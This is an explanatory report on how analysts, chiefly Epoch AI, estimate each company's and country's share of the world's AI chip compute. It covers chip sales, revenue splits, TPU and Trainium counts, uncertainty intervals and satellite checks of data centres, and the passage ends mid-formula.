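# Errors in estimates of compute share, and whether a majority could be passed unnoticed

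## What is a share of the world's AI compute, and why would passing half matter?

AI compute is the calculating capacity of the chips that people build or buy mainly to train and run artificial intelligence models. A holder's compute share is its AI compute divided by the world total. Researchers and governments follow these shares because a developer with more chips can train larger models, try more research ideas and serve more users. All of the shares are estimates, because nobody publishes an audited count of the world's AI chips or of who holds them. Analysts work instead from chip sales, company accounts, electricity use, building permits and satellite images. Most of the detailed public figures come from one research organisation, Epoch AI. Some chips have no known owner, and smugglers have carried others into China in breach of US export controls. How far off could the estimates be,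 and could one company or state hold more than half of the world's AI compute without outsiders noticing?

### What counts as an AI chip

A computer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and runs the model by multiplying and adding with those numbers again for every word of an answer. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip with the right design can do many of them at the same time. The general-purpose processor in a laptop is poorly suited to this work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about very fast AI progress, defines AI chips by how well they perform such parallel calculation. The cut-off is just below the A100, the best chip that the American company Nvidia sold in 2021. The definition includes roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's later H100. Nvidia's chips are graphics processing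 units (GPUs), and Google's are tensor processing units (TPUs).

AI developers need these chips in very large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That works out to tens of thousands of H100s per run. Running finished models also takes chips. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve about a billion users.

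Which chips to count is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the world totals, covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei, which together supply the large majority of AI compute. It leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, which are made in far smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's. The total therefore deliberately excludes a small part of the world's capacity.

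### One unit for different chips

A plain count of chips would mislead, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They take the chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers that occupy eight binary digits), divide it by the peak speed of an H100, multiply by the number of chips, and add up the results for all chip types:

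H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPUv7 can perform roughly 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A company with a million TPUv7s and half a million H100s would have 2.8 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

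Other chips are compared with the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The comparison uses 8-bit numbers because the large laboratories now use them both to train and to run models. Epoch AI explains that choosing a different length would usually change little, because a chip's peak speed tends to halve when the length of the numbers doubles.

The H100e is based on chip specifications, but a chip's memory, connections to other chips and software all affect how much useful work it does. On Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The H100e is adequate for comparing American companies' fleets, but less reliable for Huawei's chips, whose rated speed may be a poor guide to their performance.

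### Shares, holders and the majority line

If one holder has AI compute C and the world total is T, the holder's compute share is C ÷ T. The holder passes the majority line when C exceeds T − C, meaning it has more AI compute than everyone else combined. With a world total of 20 million H100e, the line is at 10 million.

The "holder" of a chip could mean its owner, who has title to it, its user, who runs work on it, or its controller, who can decide what runs on it. For AI chips these are often different companies. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, but owned very little of it, because it rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The public figures for compute share go by owner, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI doesn't apply a strict legal or financial test of ownership, so a data centre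 with outside investors may still count as one technology company's property.

### The figures for the end of 2025

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e in all, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 article *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Perhaps 16 million of that was running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. The 20 million is the better base for shares of ownership, since a company owns its chips before it switches them on. The figure is rounded and has changed before. When Epoch AI opened its sales database in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million.

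Google is the largest single owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of that, with a plausible range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Google would have to double its holding, with the world total unchanged, to reach half.

Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the very large data centre companies known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter item gives lower figures of about two-thirds and about 60%. The gap between the two 2025 figures is four or five percentage points, or nearly a million H100e, which is a fair indication of how much these estimates can vary between publications. On either figure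 the five companies together own well over half, but they compete with one another, and none of them makes decisions for the rest.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100e, excluding smuggled chips. That leaves nearly a quarter of the total for everyone else: the AI company xAI, smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of this group. Unattributed chips are those in the world total whose owner nobody has identified. Uncounted chips are missing from the total, so finding them would change the total as well as their owner's share.

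Shares look very different when compute is counted by country rather than by company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. By location, one country is already far past half, and reaching that share required no concealment. A government has substantial legal power over what is on its territory, but most of the chips in the United States belong to private companies that choose their own customers and projects. A majority located in one country is therefore weaker evidence of concentrated power than a majority under one controller.

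These figures are also going out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues also report that the amount of new capacity chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100e of them, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute that the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If the total stock grows at the same rate as quarterly sales, it will be roughly 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, but if it is even approximately right, chips sold during 2026 will make up more than half of the world's AI compute by then, and the ownership figures for 2025 do not cover them.

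### Why half?

People who worry about concentrated power point out that compute limits how much AI anyone can use. A holder with more chips can run more copies of a model to write software, analyse intelligence or do scientific research. Some of that work can go into improving AI, which may lengthen the holder's lead. As long as every holder stays below half, the others can in principle outmatch any one of them by pooling their chips. Google has a quarter of the world's AI compute, so its rivals together have three times its capacity. A holder with 55% would have more compute than all its rivals even if they merged their chips into a single project, which competing companies and governments would find very hard to do.

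That reasoning makes half a natural threshold to consider, but it is an informal one. No known law, treaty or official body sets it, and Epoch AI identified no level as dangerous when it announced its ownership figures. Laws with compute thresholds apply them to something else. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of who owns the chips. Competition law offers a closer parallel. In *AKZO v Commission* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice treated a market share of 50% as evidence of a dominant position, barring exceptional circumstances. But that case concerned a company's sales in a market, which differ from a stock of chips.

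There is a good case against treating any single share as a warning threshold. Some of the world's strongest models at the end of 2025 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, yet Epoch AI's best guess is that the three companies together had under 4 million H100e, less than a fifth of the total. A share below half is therefore weak evidence about who is ahead. A company could also pass half and rent most of its chips to its competitors, so passing half would justify a closer look at who controls the chips.

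### How the estimates express doubt

Epoch AI usually gives a central estimate and a 90% interval, which is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator judges the uncertainty well, the true value will fall above the range about one time in twenty, and below it equally often. In most of the sales database's intervals, the top is about twice the bottom.

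The intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input to see how widely the results spread. In an invented example, an analyst wants to estimate how many chips a company bought last year. The best guess for its spending is $30 billion, with a 90% interval of $24 billion to $37.5 billion. The best guess for the price is $30,000 a chip, with a 90% interval of $25,000 to $36,000. Dividing $30 billion by $30,000 gives one million chips. A computer then picks a spending figure at random, with values near the best guess more likely than values far from it, picks a price in the same way, and divides the first by the second. It does this 10,000 times and sorts the answers from smallest to largest. The middle answer is the median, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval. If the errors in spending and price are independent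 and log-normal, those ends are about 750,000 and 1.33 million chips.

Pairing the lowest spending with the highest price, and the highest spending with the lowest price, would give a wider range of 667,000 to 1.5 million. The simulation's range is narrower because large errors in spending and price seldom push the result in the same direction.

The intervals in real estimates can be wide enough to leave a ranking uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute use at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Its median for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is lower, at 1.58 million, but the interval is wider, from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. OpenAI probably used more compute than DeepMind, but DeepMind could have used a good deal more than OpenAI.

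Two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is not in doubt. If Nvidia had shipped 10% fewer chips than analysts believe, the estimates for Microsoft, Meta and the world total would all be too high, but the two companies would stay in the same order and their shares would hardly change. Epoch AI warns its readers about such correlated errors. When an error affects every owner alike, a compute share is somewhat more reliable than a raw chip count. An error in dividing the chips among their owners distorts the shares more, because chips wrongly credited to one company are missing from another's total.

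An interval also covers only the uncertainties included in the model. If the model leaves out the possibility of a secret government data centre, the interval won't reflect it, however many random draws are made. Epoch AI bases its input ranges on evidence where it can, but its *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that "there is also some guesswork involved". Fuller data on ordinary sales exist, but industry research firms sell the most detailed data privately. Epoch AI relies heavily on the research these firms make public, and advises readers not to treat its figures as a substitute for their private research.

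## How are shares worked out from chip sales and company accounts?

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, and they hardly ever name the buyers. But most must publish their revenue, so Epoch AI uses that to estimate how many chips each maker has sold, then divides the chips among the likely buyers. Most of this work concerns Nvidia, because its chips make up most of the world's AI compute and go to many customers.

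### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The calculation begins with the quarterly revenue of Nvidia's data centre division, which sells all of its mainstream AI chips. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* divides this into $43.0 billion for computing and $8.2 billion for networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI leaves out the networking revenue and deducts a few per cent more for software and cloud services. A 3% deduction would leave about $41.7 billion.

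The next step is to split the revenue among Nvidia's products. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by model, but its executives often give partial figures when discussing results with investors. In this quarter, most of the revenue came from two Blackwell-generation chips, the B200 and the newer B300. The older Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, accounted for a small amount. The chip counts and prices in Epoch AI's quarterly data imply roughly the split below. Dividing each product's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

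| Chip | Share of revenue | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 65% | $27.1 billion | $43,000 | 630,000 | 1.59 million |
| B200 | 30% | $12.5 billion | $37,000 | 340,000 | 0.85 million |
| H100 and H200 | 5% | $2.1 billion | $25,000 | 83,000 | 0.08 million |
| Total | 100% | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | 2.5 million |

Revenue is the most certain number in the table and price the least. Nvidia sells most B200s in racks of 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, while analysts at the bank HSBC estimate $2.6 million. Some of that money pays for networking, and other companies supply some of the parts. Epoch AI allows for this and uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. The same $12.5 billion would have bought about 380,000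 B200s at the lower price and about 300,000 at the higher.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check the results. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But the revenue that Epoch AI had assigned to Hopper totaled about $126 billion, enough for 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI's model uses prices between those two figures in most years and gives a count of 4.3 million.

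This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to help set the prices in its model. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that its code had been using higher Nvidia prices than intended. With the mistake fixed, the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it had been before.

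Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell processors sold by October 2025, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so this means 3 million chips in the usual sense. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If Huang's totals are right, the model counts 460,000 too few Blackwells and 300,000 too many Hoppers, a net shortfall of about 0.9 million H100e, or 4% of a world total of 20 million. The shortfall would be smaller if many of the missing chips were B100s, a cheaper and less powerful Blackwell model that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

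This problem will recur with new products. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had not booked any revenue from Rubin by the quarter ending in July 2026. Once it does, analysts will need a price and a revenue share for Rubin too, when they have the least evidence for either. Chips also enter the count when Nvidia delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server maker, which can be months before anyone uses them.

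### Which customers make up "about half"?

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. The share is nearly always about half, but Nvidia has changed which group of customers it describes. Epoch AI collected the statements and worked out which companies each one probably covers.

| Quarter ending | Share of data centre revenue | Nvidia's name for the group | Companies probably included |
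|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| October 2025 | no figure | | |
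| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | hyperscalers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta |

Meta is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, but it isn't a cloud provider because it doesn't rent out computing. If four cloud providers accounted for half of the revenue in mid-2025, adding Meta brings the share to about 60%. By January 2026 the same five companies accounted for only slightly more than half, and Epoch AI uses 53% for that quarter. Someone who read "about half" both times, without noticing that the first figure covered four companies and the second covered five, would miss a considerable fall in the five companies' share.

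Only the last row has direct support from Nvidia, whose finance chief said on a call that the figure covered the top five customers. The members of the earlier groups are inferred. If Nvidia had been including Meta all along, the five hyperscalers would have bought about 50% of its chips in the first half of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of their holdings would be too high.

The percentage is Nvidia's own estimate. Many of its chips go first to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, which sell the finished machines to the companies that will use them. Nvidia says in its annual report that it estimates these indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Epoch AI assumes that "about half" covers both direct and indirect sales. This is reasonable, because so much hardware passes through server makers that the hyperscalers' direct purchases alone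 could hardly make up half of revenue.

Nvidia was still giving a similar figure in the summer of 2026. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*, reported that companies other than the hyperscalers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data center sales, and that its total quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion. At that scale, each percentage point that analysts assign to the wrong group represents several times as many dollars as it did in 2024.

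### Dividing the half among five companies

Nvidia doesn't say how much each hyperscaler buys. Epoch AI relies on two sets of outside estimates, from Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia, and adjusts them for 2025.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: the same, 2025 |
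|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no figure | 125,000 | about 5% | 7% to 8% |

Epoch AI's percentages are higher than Bloomberg's partly because Epoch AI divides by Nvidia's data centre revenue, while Bloomberg divides by all of Nvidia's revenue, which includes sales of gaming and other chips. The data centre division brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of all revenue is between 21% and 22% of data centre revenue.

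Omdia's counts need more adjustment. They come to 1.2 million chips for the five companies, but Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales that year is well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covers only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore scales the five counts to total 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a level it chose to fit Bloomberg's figures with an allowance for Oracle. After scaling, Omdia's numbers are still evidence of how much Microsoft bought compared with Meta or Amazon, but they are no longer an independent check on the five companies' total.

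Neither firm's published estimates cover much of 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI used capital spending as a check. This is the money that companies report spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which get most of their AI compute from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was rapidly increasing its spending, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI thought that unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

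The reasoning is plausible but loose, since Meta may have put more of its money into buildings and power that year. Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases directly from each company's capital spending. This gave about 11% for Meta, which is unchanged, and about 18% for Microsoft, which is three points lower. Epoch AI judged these results consistent with the analysts' figures and kept its own figures.

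The amount of compute at stake in Meta's case is small. Oracle's 7% to 8% comes to just over 500,000 H100e for the first three quarters of 2025, so two percentage points over the same period equal about 130,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world total.

Oracle's share has the weakest support. For 2024 it rests on a single estimate, by Omdia, of 125,000 chips. For 2025 Epoch AI had no analyst's figure, so it compared capital spending instead. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta did in the calendar year, which would imply that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and had told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment. Press reports are not much help, because their figures can be hard to reconcile with chip prices. The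 *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Texas, but at usual prices that many chips would cost about $20 billion.

Capital spending is even less informative about Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on chips of their own design and Amazon also builds warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, and thinks a share as low as 5% or as high as 15% is unlikely. Its evidence includes press reports that each had placed orders worth $10 billion or more for Blackwell racks. If Google's true share were 15%, it would have about 400,000 more H100e than estimated from the first three quarters of 2025 alone, or two percentage points of the world total. The estimates for the other hyperscalers would then have to fall by most of that amount, because Nvidia's statements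 limit how much the hyperscalers can have bought in total.

### The correction for bulk discounts

A company that accounts for 20% of Nvidia's revenue gets 20% of its chips only if every buyer pays the same price. Hyperscalers probably pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5% to 10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than smaller cloud companies do, and Epoch AI adjusts its chip counts for this.

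Suppose that ordinary customers pay a price p for each chip, that hyperscalers get a discount d, and that hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips. Hyperscalers then pay p × (1 − d), and the average price across all customers is:

average price = h × p × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p × (1 − h×d)

The total chip count comes from dividing revenue by this average price. Since hyperscalers pay less than the average, each of their dollars buys more chips than the calculation assumes. The correction is the average price divided by the price that they actually pay:

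correction = p × (1 − h×d) ÷ [p × (1 − d)] = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5%, this is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With a discount of 10%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price, so if their spending makes up half of Nvidia's revenue, they get 51% to 53% of its chips.

In this derivation, h is a share of chips, but Nvidia's "about half" is a share of revenue. If the calculation starts from a revenue share r, the correction becomes 1 ÷ [1 − d × (1 − r)]. For the same discounts, this gives 1.03 to 1.05, which is too close to the earlier result for the difference to matter.

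A larger uncertainty is whether the smaller cloud companies in SemiAnalysis's comparison pay what other customers pay. Nvidia has reasons to offer them good prices, since it invests in some of them to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. Businesses that buy only a few racks may pay more. But even if the hyperscalers got a 20% discount, twice the top of the reported range, their share of the chips would rise only from 50% to about 56%.

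### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. It designs them with Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google, so Google's purchases appear in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and related equipment in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that came from custom processors such as the TPU, and Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $12 billion of it.

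TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the cost of production. It adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then divides the total by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a margin of 60%. Epoch AI puts the price at $9,800 to $14,700, but one research firm put it at $8,000.

Mistakes about which TPU version Google was buying can distort the estimate more than mistakes about price. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older TPUv5e, with the capacity of 74,000 H100s. The same money buys 240,000 of the later TPUv6e, with the capacity of 226,000 H100s, or about three times as much compute. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the mix of versions, so the estimate depends heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, after talking to some of them, Epoch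 AI concluded that Google had switched to new versions faster than Epoch had assumed. This revision raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, although the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, and their maker has never released a count of them, whereas Nvidia has disclosed figures for Hopper and Blackwell. A further upward revision of 36% to the TPU estimate would add 1.4 million H100e and raise Google's share of the world total from 25% to about 30%.

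Epoch AI credits every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, but assigning all of Broadcom's custom chips to Google in 2026 would overstate Google's share. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s from Broadcom, and the deliveries planned for 2026 would amount to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describes growing shipments for Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance the project, which makes it harder to say who owns the chips. Broadcom has also begun shipping a processor that OpenAI designed for itself.

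Amazon provided a total that could be used to check Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of them, based on what it knew about two large data centres. Epoch AI noted in its data that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. In February Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed". In March Epoch AI cut its estimate by about 1.1 million chips, or roughly 740,000 H100e.

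The new figure is still uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or already in use, and Amazon's statement described February, not the end of December. Epoch AI also leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because it has too little information about the chip. It attributes all of Amazon's chips to Amazon because it has seen no reports of direct sales to anyone else.

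AMD's chips pose a smaller problem of the same kind as Nvidia's. AMD reports its AI processors together with its ordinary server processors, and Epoch AI divides the AI chips among buyers using another Omdia estimate. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024, and Microsoft about 30%. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share. Epoch AI puts all of Huawei's chips in a single category for Chinese companies.

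### Chips without an identified owner

Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies whose holdings it can estimate and puts the rest, mostly Nvidia chips, in a category called "Other". The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the AI compute from Nvidia chips, and xAI owns at least 3%. Roughly a quarter remains after subtracting these shares and the separate estimates for CoreWeave and Chinese buyers.

Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, may own more than half of that remainder. They buy AI chips and rent them out, usually to AI developers and other businesses. There are dozens of them, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. CoreWeave is by far the largest, and it publishes enough about its equipment for Epoch AI to estimate its holding separately.

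Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for computing projects that governments outside the United States promote in their national interest. It said that the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Despite the name, companies seem to own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the sovereign AI and neocloud groups together would count some chips twice.

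The rest belongs to businesses that buy their own equipment and to research laboratories. Tesla told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, uses about 44,500 AMD chips. "Other" includes some holdings with known owners, such as these, so it is a little larger than the true stock of unattributed chips.

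The category probably also includes most of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI assumes that these passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies rather than the hyperscalers. If so, Nvidia's revenue already includes them, and the uncertainty is about who has them now.

"Other" is calculated by subtracting the named companies' shares from the world total rather than counted separately, so any error in a named company's share causes an opposite error in "Other". If Oracle bought fewer chips than assumed and no other named company bought more, the remaining chips belong in "Other", but no further evidence about that category would reveal the mistake.

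### The double count of April 2026

The first published version of the ownership data contained an error in this subtraction. Epoch AI launched the database on 6 April 2026 and reported nine days later that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" (Epoch AI, 2026). The chips were therefore counted twice, once under Oracle and once among the unattributed chips, which inflated both "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%.

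Oracle's own estimate didn't change, but a total that is too large makes every named company's share too small. Google's 5 million H100e would be 24% of 21 million, compared with 25% of 20 million. The mistake probably also accounts for most of the gap between the two published figures for the five hyperscalers. Their 71% in Epoch AI's later analysis is 14.2 million H100e out of 20 million. The same 14.2 million would be 68% of 21 million, close to the "about two-thirds" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

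Epoch AI could detect the discrepancy using its separate sales database, which counts chips regardless of who bought them. The totals in the sales and ownership databases should match, and after the correction they did. Comparing them can reveal chips that were counted twice or left out of the ownership data, but not chips assigned to the wrong company, since that error doesn't change the total.

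### Retired, failed and missing chips

Epoch AI estimates the world total by adding up chip sales since 2022, without subtracting chips that have failed or been retired. It expects this to make little difference, because sales have grown so fast that most of the chips were sold recently.

Epoch AI's quarterly data show how large the effect of scrapped chips could be. The chips in its table from 2022 come to about 0.3 million H100e, and those from 2023 to another 1.3 million. If owners had scrapped every chip from 2022, the total of 20 million would fall by less than 2%. If they had scrapped every chip from both years, it would fall by 8%. Both assumptions are extreme, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. Even in the second case, if none of the scrapped chips were Google's, Google's share would rise only from 25% to about 27%.

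Newer chips can also fail, but failures would change the shares only if some owners ran older or less reliable equipment than others. Owners may also differ in how soon they replace working chips. Epoch AI assumes in its CoreWeave estimate that the company retired about half of its 2022 chips within a year, even though the world total counts all chips indefinitely.

The total also leaves out some chips that do exist. It excludes Nvidia's unsold and undelivered stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and chips from before 2022, or before 2024 for several makers. It also omits some manufacturers altogether, among them Intel and the start-ups Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks that all the AI chip families it omits, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. With a counted total of 20 million H100e, the omitted families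 could add up to 2.2 million more. The evidence for this limit includes industry estimates, supplies of specialised memory and what Epoch AI calls "tacit knowledge", meaning that its analysts would expect to have heard if another company had reached AMD's scale.

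## How well can power use, permits and satellite images check the count?

Installed chips draw electricity and give off heat, and outsiders can estimate both without seeing a company's accounts. Epoch AI does this in a survey of individual AI data centres, which is separate from its sales and ownership databases. For each site, it estimates the IT power (the electricity drawn by the computing equipment) and converts this into a number of chips. If the results differed greatly from the sales figures, at least one of the two would be wrong.

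### Finding a site

Most sites enter the survey through news reports, company announcements, social media or commercial databases. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its analysts knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

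In a satellite image, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in the equipment around it. Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top, and backup generators look like plainer boxes in rows along the walls. A substation nearly always connects the site to the grid, although in China it is often indoors. The cooling is the most useful clue because the owner can hardly do without it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data centre rack. Liquid carries the heat out of the room, and large outdoor equipment has to release it into the air.

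Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, treats coloured smears over the cooling fans as a sign that the fans were turning when the satellite took the picture. Water vapour above the cooling towers is another sign that a site is running.

### From fans to megawatts

To estimate how much heat a cooling unit can remove, Epoch AI uses its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. It worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

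IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence about a site.

An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions. This confirms the estimate of cooling capacity from the fans, but not the estimate of IT power from cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW, well under half of that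 cooling capacity.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has found smaller errors. Where it could compare the model's results with another figure, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 100 MW would probably have between 71 and 140 MW. But it adjusted the model using the same reference cases, so the errors at new sites may be larger.

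Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake with a more plausible result would be harder to notice. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

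Permits are a second source of evidence. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US operators normally have to file for a permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, but at the largest sites they increasingly install much less. Gas turbines need permits too, and the applications sometimes include blueprints. But permits describe plans, which can change. The developer Crusoe, for example, cut one Texas project from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Authorities in many places outside the United States don't put permits online.

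### One site from image to chips

The evidence is unusually good for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus of eight buildings where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Images show substations, gas turbines and rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, one from the cooling model and the others from company reports and chip counts. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by a PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, close to the 103 MW previously reported by Crusoe, which built the site.

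The next formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

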